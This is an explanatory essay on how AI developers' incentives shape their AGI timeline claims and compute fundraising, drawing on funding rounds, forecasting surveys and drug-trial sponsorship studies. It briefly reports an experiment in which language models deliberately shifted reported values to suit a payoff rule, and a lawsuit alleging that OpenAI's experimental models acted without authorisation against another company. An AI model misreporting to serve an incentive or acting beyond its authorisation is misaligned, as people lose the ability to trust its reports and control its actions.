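# Incentives of AI Developers in Framing AGI Timelines and Allocating Compute

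## What AGI, timelines and compute mean, and who makes the claims

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive or economically valuable work. The handful of companies trying to develop it also tell the public how close it is, and they raise very large sums of money to build it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) place leaders of the top AI laboratories among the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. One of those laboratories, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) that it had raised $40 billion, partly to expand its computing infrastructure. It credited its partner SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, with helping to "pave the way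 toward AGI". The announcement gives no date for AGI, so investors who want one have to rely on what executives say elsewhere.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant describes a 2019 event where an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company would earn revenue. Altman replied that nobody at OpenAI knew. He said the company had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, and Altman told them he meant it.

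A timeline claim is a public statement about when AGI, or a named step towards it, will arrive. Such claims can concern anything from the present week to the distant future. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached one such step, an "automated research intern". By then, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, who headed the chipmaker Nvidia, were speaking openly of AGI's arrival.

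### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper to distinguish general intelligence from the "expert systems" of the time, programs built for a single specialism. John McCarthy, who coined the older term "artificial intelligence", said in 1973 that he had done so while trying to get money for a summer study. Merchant takes this as a sign that the field's vocabulary has served to attract funders from the start. That seems right, though a term chosen to attract funders can still describe something real.

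OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, set a much harder test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring the system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definitions differ in how much work the system must master ("most" or "every"), which humans it must outperform, and whether physical labour counts.

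Suppose a system outperforms ordinary workers at programming, bookkeeping, translation, legal drafting and other tasks that together make up 60 per cent of the work the economy pays for, but is a mediocre negotiator. It would be AGI under OpenAI's definition but would fail the institute's test, because a system fails if it is weak in even one occupation. It would also fail that test if it beat the average accountant but lost to the best tenth of accountants.

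A system could also pass the institute's test but fail OpenAI's. One that beats the best professionals at every desk job in the world but cannot nurse a patient or mend a pipe would pass the institute's test. Whether it would pass OpenAI's depends on whether desk work makes up more than half of all economically valuable work, and that depends on whether work is measured by wages, hours or tasks. OpenAI's short definition doesn't specify which measure to use.

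Differences of this kind move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" in the same survey was 2116, which is 69 years later. Changing how the question was framed, with the definition held fixed, could shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. The RAND team concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines and that plenty remains when everyone uses the same one. (By their own account, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the primary draft of the study, under human direction and fact-checking. That is an odd provenance for work on those companies' prospects, although the survey figures come from elsewhere.)

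The RAND paper also distinguishes between when a system *can* do the work, when firms put it to use, and when society changes as a result. A developer who says "AGI by 2028" may mean any of these. If the developer specifies neither a definition nor a stage, it can pick whichever one fits when 2028 comes. The choice matters in practice because the word AGI has had legal consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

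### What compute is for

Compute is the computing capacity a company needs to develop and run AI models: chips, the data centres that house them, and the time the chips spend running.

Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, in which many thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training material. Research compute goes into the experiments around that run, such as training small trial models and testing new methods, including ones that turn out not to work. Inference compute is used to respond to users. Every request to ChatGPT uses a little, so the total grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each request.

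Customers pay directly for inference, but companies spend money on training and research well before they have anything to sell, and they never recover some of it. So when a company says it needs more compute, it may mean that it has more customers than its chips can serve, which outsiders can compare with its sales. Or it may be forecasting that a larger training run, or more experiments, will produce something far more capable.

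Funding announcements tend to combine present demand and AGI as reasons for investment. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment, OpenAI gave customer demand as its first reason and said that meeting it required "compute, distribution, and capital". Further down, OpenAI added that the money would also speed its mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. When the round closed at $122 billion, OpenAI said that compute "advances research, improves products, expands access", without separating these uses. The announcements don't show how much of the investment is based on present demand and how much on AGI.

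### The developers and who pays them

The companies that train the most capable general models, often called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their sources of funding differ a lot.

OpenAI depends on private investors. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders and backers, and in 2019 it still had no revenue. By March 2026, a funding round valued it at $852 billion. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake that OpenAI valued at more than $180 billion in the February announcement, so the nonprofit also gains when investors value the company more highly. According to unnamed people familiar with the deal, cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, OpenAI set out later that year to raise at least $30 billion at a value of $1.4 trillion, but scaled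 the plan back during a fall in AI shares. It closed a first portion of about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company raised $141.1 billion in its first years, and in November 2026 it became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange in its own right. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the public sale raised $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion. Most of the money went to the company. The co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the offer price.

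Control of Anthropic isn't proportional to ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A single special share gives the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. Another class of stock carries no vote, and its holders are mainly "strategic business partners".

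Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of larger firms. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $500 million. Both parent companies earn most of their money from advertising and can spend it on AI without raising venture capital, though they still have to justify the spending to shareholders.

Musk's xAI has been a division of his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, since February 2026. According to the Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*, the AI business took 76 per cent of the group's $10.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $2.47 billion. Starlink, the satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $1.19 billion, less than half of that loss. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, so people who invested in its rocket business also invested in a frontier AI developer.

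Nvidia sells the chips that most of this work runs on, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres. All four suppliers own shares in developers that buy from them. Of the $110 billion OpenAI raised in February 2026, Amazon put in $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had formed a partnership with Amazon and would get inference compute from Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* names Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD as investors in Anthropic, with Nvidia due to buy $10 billion of stock in the private placement. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

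Rivals also supply each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. That monthly payment is nearly four times the revenue of SpaceX's AI division in the whole first quarter of 2026. Musk therefore profits from demand for Claude while selling a competing product.

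A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer gains twice when people believe that AGI is near, because it sells more chips or data-centre time and its shares rise in value. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a real signal about AI's future, because it reflects informed bets by people with their own money at risk. That reasoning is fair for a pension fund but weaker for a supplier. When Nvidia invests in a company that spends heavily on Nvidia chips, some of the money returns as sales, so Nvidia risks less than the headline figure.

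Developers' commitments to suppliers add to the pressure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand before the share sale. Anthropic may be able to meet them, since the payments are spread over many years and its revenue is growing fast, but it will need to keep growing or raising money for a long time. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic described a market of about $40 trillion to investors, based on its estimate of the value of the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. That is a reasonable figure for the market only if AI can do much of their work.

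### Sincere, accurate, profitable

Whether a developer believes its own timeline claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the developer gains from making it are three separate questions. People arguing about AGI often confuse them. Those who say "They only say it to raise money" are accusing developers of insincerity on the evidence that they benefit. Sincerity is treated as if it were accuracy when someone argues that "The people building it are frightened, so it must be close."

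Altman's answer in 2019 shows that whether a claim is sincere, whether it benefits the company and whether it is accurate are separate questions. Merchant, a critic of the company, sees no reason to doubt that Altman was sincere, but also argues that talk of AGI has brought in investment, recruits and business customers. As for accuracy, OpenAI did find a way to make money without AGI's help, by selling subscriptions and business access to chatbots. This tells us little about whether or when AGI will arrive.

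Merchant is harder on Musk, who in 2014 called AI "our biggest existential threat". He suggests that Musk's private worry may have been that he was missing a business opportunity, and points to a November 2015 email in which Musk told OpenAI's other founders how valuable it would be to have the public rooting for them. The email is good evidence that Musk knew the story was useful, but not that he thought it false, since people who believe in a danger can also notice that warning of it helps them. Altman's letters from the same year suggest he was sincere, because what he told Musk privately about the difficulty of stopping AI fits what he was publishing on his blog. But he wanted Musk's backing, so he had a reason to be persuasive even in private.

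Resignations are harder to explain as salesmanship. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly supported him. Axios quotes Hubinger as saying that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. There is little reason to doubt that both men meant what they wrote. Hubinger's estimate could still be badly wrong in either direction, because there are no past cases to check it against.

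People can profit from a belief whether or not it is true, and a salesman's forecast may come true even if he privately doubts it. When Huang invoked AGI that same month, Nvidia's financial interest was obvious, since it sold the chips and held shares in the companies buying them. But finding out whether the newest model outperforms people at most economically valuable work requires testing it on that work, and Nvidia's shareholdings don't affect the answer.

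## How an incentive can distort a forecast

Nvidia's stake in AI may still affect what Huang says about AGI. A financial interest can influence a public forecast in at least five ways. The speaker may say something they don't believe (deliberate misstatement), or come to believe something because it suits them (motivated reasoning). The company may have attracted people who already believed it (selection). A speaker can also tell the truth but leave out the inconvenient parts (selective emphasis), or define "AGI" so that the claim is true (convenient definition). Only deliberate misstatement is lying. Any of the five can lead someone to say "AGI is two years away", so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the statement itself.

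### Five routes from incentive to claim

Deliberate misstatement is easiest to see in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what the speaker knew. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 to report to a listener, under a payoff rule that sometimes favoured exaggeration. When the rule favoured accuracy, the models reported the number exactly. When it favoured the listener's estimate being 0.01 too high, 99.5 per cent of the reports fell within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01. Whatever one makes of a language model's intentions, these reports fit the pattern of deliberate misstatement, because the models had the true number and reported one shifted by the amount the rule favoured.

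Chief executives don't know when AGI will arrive, so a missed forecast isn't enough to show that one of them was insincere. The evidence has to come from a gap between what they say in public and what they write or do in private. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that this didn't come true. Marcus, a persistent critic of such forecasts, offered to bet Musk a million dollars against that one and again against a later one, and Musk didn't respond. His silence is weak evidence of insincerity, because he could have had many reasons to ignore Marcus.

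People's decisions about their own money are better evidence of what they believe. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used personal housing transactions to test whether the managers who packaged American mortgages into securities knew in 2004–2006 that a crash was coming. Managers who knew should have sold their own homes or put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups aggressively increased their exposure to housing. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng says there is "little evidence" that these bankers anticipated the crash, and that people should instead ask whether the bankers were caught up in the hype too.

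This test is harder to run on AI developers. Anthropic's co-founders sold shares when the company listed, but anyone whose wealth is concentrated in one company has a reason to sell some of their shares, whatever they believe about AGI.

If the bankers believed in what they were selling, they may have talked themselves into it. This is hard to show because people usually argue for things they already believe. Debating tournaments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments after they had learned their side and prepared for fifteen minutes, but before they spoke. The debaters thought a factual statement was more likely to be true if it helped their side. They also gave their side better odds of winning in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

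The researchers paid for accurate answers, so the debaters had a reason to report what they really thought. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no statistically significant difference, and neither did an hour of listening to the other side. Part of the cause seems to be that debaters searched harder for arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for this. The same thing could happen at a company whose staff spend every working day on reasons why the next model will succeed. Debaters who happened to agree with their assigned side got higher scores.

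The effects were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation on two of the three measures. They could be larger for an executive, who argues the same side for years with far more money at stake, but an executive also has more to lose from being wrong. Evidence of motivated reasoning at a developer would be that people's private forecasts moved to earlier dates after they took the job or the shares, while the forecasts of similar people elsewhere stayed the same.

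If a person's forecasts were already early before they joined, selection is the better explanation. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as temperament or a view of technological history, are more likely to enter the field, and that the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. The field's average forecast can then be too early even if nobody in it changed their mind to suit an employer.

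AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, tested this on a collection of public predictions known as the MIRI dataset. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, in predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for people working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts concludes from gaps like these that published forecasts are probably too early "by roughly decades".

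The argument for selection bias is stronger than the estimate of its size, which relies on only 41 statements made over at least twelve years. Only six of them came from the "everyone else" group. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested that computer scientists and other academics held similar views. AI Impacts also concedes that AGI researchers may know more. If human-level AI does arrive in the early 2030s, much of what looks like bias in those figures will turn out to have been expertise.

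Selection also weakens a common defence of AI executives. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, years before the company existed. That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic's money produced his beliefs, but people who took superintelligence seriously in 2013 were also more likely to found an AI company than people who thought the idea silly.

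A developer can distort a forecast through selective emphasis without believing anything false. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, contrasts two of Altman's statements. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Addressing Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but left out that threat. Nothing he listed was false, but he may have changed his mind in those eight years, so the example isn't conclusive. A better test would compare what one person tells investors, legislators and staff in the same month.

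Economists treat withholding and lying as different problems. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models in which speakers can withhold facts but not lie from models in which they can say anything. When listeners know that a speaker has a fact, they can learn something if the speaker leaves it out. If people know that a developer ran ten tests and published nine results, they will guess about the tenth. Outsiders often can't make this inference because they don't know how many tests a developer ran.

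*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. It cites OpenAI's definition, which measures AGI by economically valuable work, and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Without a definition, it is hard to show that Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has missed its target. But a company may benefit from a definition without having chosen it for that reason. A company that hopes to sell software to employers, for example, might think in terms of work anyway.

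Musk's forecasts show how a change of wording makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as the 2024 forecast with a later date. But the claim also changed, from AI being smarter than any one human to AI being superhuman at every task that doesn't involve moving physical things, so Musk's defenders can call it a new forecast. One can detect a convenient definition by asking the forecaster for a date under a definition that somebody else fixed beforehand. If an unusually early date then moves into line with other people's, the forecaster's own definition had made it early.

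### What funding does to drug trials

Nobody can yet measure how much money has influenced AGI forecasts, because there is no agreed outcome to compare them with. Medicine, however, has a long record of trials with and without company funding. Cochrane's review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. At the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 non-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 63 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

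The usual checks on a trial's quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to support a conclusion.

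A gap like this could arise innocently if companies fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do test more effective drugs and also choose weaker drugs to compare them with. To control for both, she compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of three funded by others.

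In her data, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials that favoured their drug. It shrank after leading medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance. So the main cause was selective emphasis, applied to whole trials, and sponsors had little need to falsify results.

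Financial interests seem to distort conclusions more easily than data. A separate Cochrane review looked at authors who summarise other people's trials. It found no evidence that financial conflicts of interest changed the results they reported, though only two studies addressed that question. Authors with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as those without. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal research on cholesterol drugs, and its finding on effectiveness runs against the usual pattern. Even there, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry funding and 21 of 28 without it, although the numbers are small enough for that gap to be chance.

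The pattern persists. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

These percentages don't carry over to AGI, because AGI forecasts usually lack a drug trial's comparison group, defined outcome and set date for counting the results. These weaker checks may make the distortion worse, but that is a guess. The trials do show that qualified people working to professional standards can produce a body of evidence that favours whoever paid for it.

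### What a biased speaker can convey

A listener who knows about the bias can only partly correct for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much information gets through when the speaker and listener want different things. The model covers cheap talk, which means statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check.

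In a simple model, the nearness of AGI is a number from 0 (very far off) to 1 (very near), with every value equally likely beforehand. An executive knows the number. An investor doesn't, and wants to estimate it as accurately as possible. The executive wants the investor's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each is worse off by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between the investor's estimate and the value they want it to have.

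The executive can't credibly report an exact number. If the investor took such reports at face value, an executive who knew the truth was 0.5 would report 0.6. The investor would start subtracting 0.1, the executive would start reporting 0.7, and before long the investor couldn't learn anything from the reports.

A vaguer vocabulary does survive. Suppose the executive says "not soon" when the truth lies below some cut, t, and "soon" when it lies above. The investor's best guess is the middle of the range: t/2 after "not soon" and (1 + t)/2 after "soon". For the executive to stick to the cut, an executive exactly at t must find the two messages equally good. That executive wants the investor to believe t + 0.1, so t + 0.1 must lie halfway between the two guesses:

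t + 0.1 = t/2 + 1/4, which gives t = 0.3.

"Not soon" therefore covers the lowest 30 per cent of cases, and an investor who hears it estimates 0.15. "Soon" covers the other 70 per cent, and an investor who hears it estimates 0.65. An executive who knows that the truth is 0.2 wants the investor to believe 0.3. The executive says "not soon" out of self-interest, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

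Three messages won't fit. Heller (2026) derives in *Cheap talk and strategic communication* that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, a difference of 0.4 here. If the lowest range has length x, the three add up to 3x + 1.2, which is more than the scale's length of 1. At a bias of 0.25 even two messages fail, because the upper range would have to be 1.0 longer than the lower one. The executive would say "soon" whatever the truth, and the investor would learn nothing. The general rule in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) allows two messages for any bias from 1/12 up to 1/4. With a bias of only 0.01, Heller finds that seven messages fit.

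The investor in this model isn't fooled, because they know about the executive's bias and treat "soon" as only 0.65. By Heller's figures, the two-word vocabulary still cuts the investor's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But the executive can't convey a more precise message, even when it would be true. If AGI were very near, at 0.95, the executive would say "soon", the same word they would use at 0.35.

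In the model, the investor knows how biased the executive is, the executive knows the truth, and they talk only once. In practice, an investor who underestimates the bias can be badly misled, and an executive who expects to need the same investors next year may be more careful. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the theory predicts. The language models in their experiment did too, since a listener who knows that a report is always 0.01 too high can subtract 0.01 to get the true value.

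### Putting numbers on the discount

Real executives don't know when AGI will arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can account for unreliable speakers. It needs a starting probability, how often the speaker would say "soon" if AGI were coming within five years, and how often they would say it if it weren't. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real executive. The starting probability is 20 per cent.

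| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AGI comes within five years | Chance of hearing it if not | Probability of AGI within five years after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive: "soon" | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 23% |
| Independent forecaster: "soon" | 0.70 | 0.20 | about 47% |
| Chief executive: "not soon" | 0.05 | 0.20 | about 6% |
| Independent forecaster: "not soon" | 0.30 | 0.80 | about 9% |

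In 1,000 situations like this one, AGI would arrive within five years in 200, and the executive would say "soon" in 190 of those. AGI would not arrive within five years in the other 800, but the executive would still say "soon" in 640 of them. An investor would therefore hear "soon" in 830 situations, and AGI would arrive within five years in 190 of those, which gives the figure of about 23 per cent.

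The executive in this example says "soon" in 95 per cent of the cases where AGI is coming, compared with 70 per cent for the forecaster. The executive's statement is still much weaker evidence, because the executive also says "soon" so often when AGI isn't coming. If the executive said "soon" equally often in both cases, hearing it would leave the probability at 20 per cent.

If five chief executives said "soon" and their errors were independent, the probability would rise to about 37 per cent. Their errors probably aren't independent, because the companies compete for the same investors and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If all five would always say the same thing, the probability stays at 23 per cent.

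Any of the five routes could have produced the 0.80, and the arithmetic is the same for each. The route matters to anyone who wants to lower that figure, because the threat of a penalty may restrain an executive who is lying but will do less to restrain one who believes the forecast.

### Statements against interest

A chief executive's claim of "not soon" would hurt the company if people believed it. The incentive can't explain a statement against interest like this, so it deserves more weight. In the table, it changes the probability more than the same words from the independent forecaster.

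A speaker's interest isn't always obvious. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, thinks a company can benefit from warning that its product might kill everyone, even though the warning seems to go against its interest. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports his view that such warnings bring publicity, convince investors that the technology is powerful and encourage regulators to block free rival models.

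Astral Codex Ten replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The survey makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear, but they could still profit from it. Even a warning that hurts a company doesn't conflict with its interest in having people expect AGI soon, because warning that AI may soon be dangerous implies that it will soon be powerful.

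Anthropic's prospectus is a mixed case. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is an unusual thing to tell prospective shareholders. But companies going public commonly list many risks, and Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays the danger down quite a lot.

People are more convincing when they risk a personal loss than when they only make a statement. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to Astral Codex Ten, refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from disparaging the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal, like Coxon's resignation, is good evidence of sincerity.

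### Judging a claim by its source

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a well-known fallacy, and much cynicism about AI companies relies on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to dismissing warnings of danger this way, but accepts that motives "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs", which is enough to justify discounting their claims.

In the example above, the executive's "soon" raised the probability from 20 to 23 per cent. A listener who discounts the claim can reasonably stay close to their starting estimate and ask for better evidence, but "soon" is not a reason to think that AGI is far away. The exception is a claim that is weaker than expected. If everyone thought an executive would say "two years" and the executive says "ten", a later date becomes more likely.

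The starting estimate also has to come from evidence other than the executives' statements. If someone arrived at 20 per cent by reading headlines about Altman and Musk, adjusting that estimate in response to what the executives say would count the same evidence twice.

A developer's incentives are a reason to discount claims that rest on its word, but arguments and test results don't depend on anyone's word. A result that outsiders can reproduce counts for as much from a developer as it would from a university. Outsiders should still ask what the developer left unpublished, as they would with a drug company. If they suspect that results are missing, they have a reason to look for them, but the suspicion doesn't invalidate the published ones.

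Nor does discounting justify calling anyone a liar: the mortgage managers and the debaters seem to have believed what suited them.

Sceptics have interests as well. Ng runs a business that teaches people to use AI, which may do better if people see AI as a manageable tool. Marcus would have looked foolish, and might have lost a million dollars, if Musk had accepted his bet and won. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and says he isn't worried about AI, runs a $3 billion AI company. These interests are a reason to discount their forecasts as much as Altman's, but their arguments deserve the same consideration as his.

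## What developers gain or lose by saying AGI is near

When Sam Altman predicts how soon AGI will come, OpenAI's investors, staff, customers, competitors and regulators hear it. Some of these audiences reward a company for saying that AGI is near, while others may restrict it, sue it or try to build AGI first.

### Who hears the forecast

Developers' clearest reason to say that AGI is near is to attract investors, because a company that spends more than it earns needs investors to value what it might earn later. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed a draft prospectus. The same day, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*, Altman published an "expansive vision" of where AI was heading and what OpenAI would do with any money it raised.

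Anthropic made a similar appeal that autumn. Its share-sale page quotes its founders' belief that AI could "rapidly accelerate scientific innovation". *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, by Saini and Wang, quotes the prospectus's prediction that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". Neither passage gives a date, but "rapidly" suggests to investors that they won't have to wait long for these changes.

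People outside the companies can also profit from a near date. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length argument that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027 and that the free world's survival was at stake. Kannegieter (2024) points out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on that thesis.

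Grand predictions don't persuade investors to buy shares at any price, though. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was struggling on 1 December to fill even its scaled-back funding round of up to $20 billion. Investors were comparing its latest quarterly operating loss, about $13.5 billion, with Anthropic's $567 million. Both companies talk about transforming the world, so such talk couldn't give OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic.

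A near date helps developers recruit at first, because a researcher who expects AGI within a few years has a strong reason to work on it now. But staff who believe the date may also come to fear the work. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* covers a July 2026 call, after which Altman and other leaders said they supported pacing the technology's advance. In September, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ma's (2026) *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

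Customers mostly want to hear about capability. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports on Altman's appearance at Amazon's conference for cloud customers on 1 December. He said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. At the same event, OpenAI and Amazon announced that their engineers would work inside customers' businesses to put AI into use. A customer who believes Altman has a reason to start using AI before its competitors do, but also a reason to avoid a long contract for this year's model.

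Governments can react in opposite ways to claims that AGI is near. If officials think AGI is close and dangerous, they may restrict the companies developing it. If they think China is close too, they may remove obstacles for those companies. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council on 23 September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and called for global standards. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown that month, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

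Kannegieter warned in 2024 that officials who expected superintelligence within three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising the laboratories or banning some large models. A developer whose forecast is alarming enough to win government support could therefore also lose control of its company.

Talk of powerful AI can also work against a developer in court. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI's models acted without authorisation against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He alleges that OpenAI failed to contain experimental systems adequately, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes this. A company that has publicly warned about losing control of AI will probably find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen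 such an incident. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Rivals listen to a developer's claims about AGI because they have little other information about its progress. When an interviewer asked Altman on 18 November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He called this "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing. If companies can't see each other's work, they have to treat public claims as evidence of how far ahead their rivals are. An exaggeration meant for investors could then lead a competitor to spend more or test less.

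In September, Altman called it "unacceptable" to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. People who take that risk seriously may be less willing to have a data centre built near them. Anthropic lists organised opposition to data centres among the risks in its prospectus, although people have other reasons to object to them, such as their size and electricity use.

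Altman's emphasis changed with his audience, as one would expect from his incentives. On 18 November he told a business conference in New York that the moment called for "more caution, not less caution". Thirteen days later he promised cloud customers a "new renaissance", and ETV Bharat's account includes nothing from him about catastrophic risk. The two statements are compatible, since Altman had already explained, in a post quoted in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'".

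### The case that AGI talk is promotion

Some critics go further and argue that AGI talk serves mainly as promotion. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, begins by observing that developers keep saying AGI is close, although nobody agrees on what it is or how to tell when it has arrived. That description was fair in 2025, but it fits less well now that industry leaders have begun to say AGI is here, because people can test a claim about the present if the speaker says what would count as AGI.

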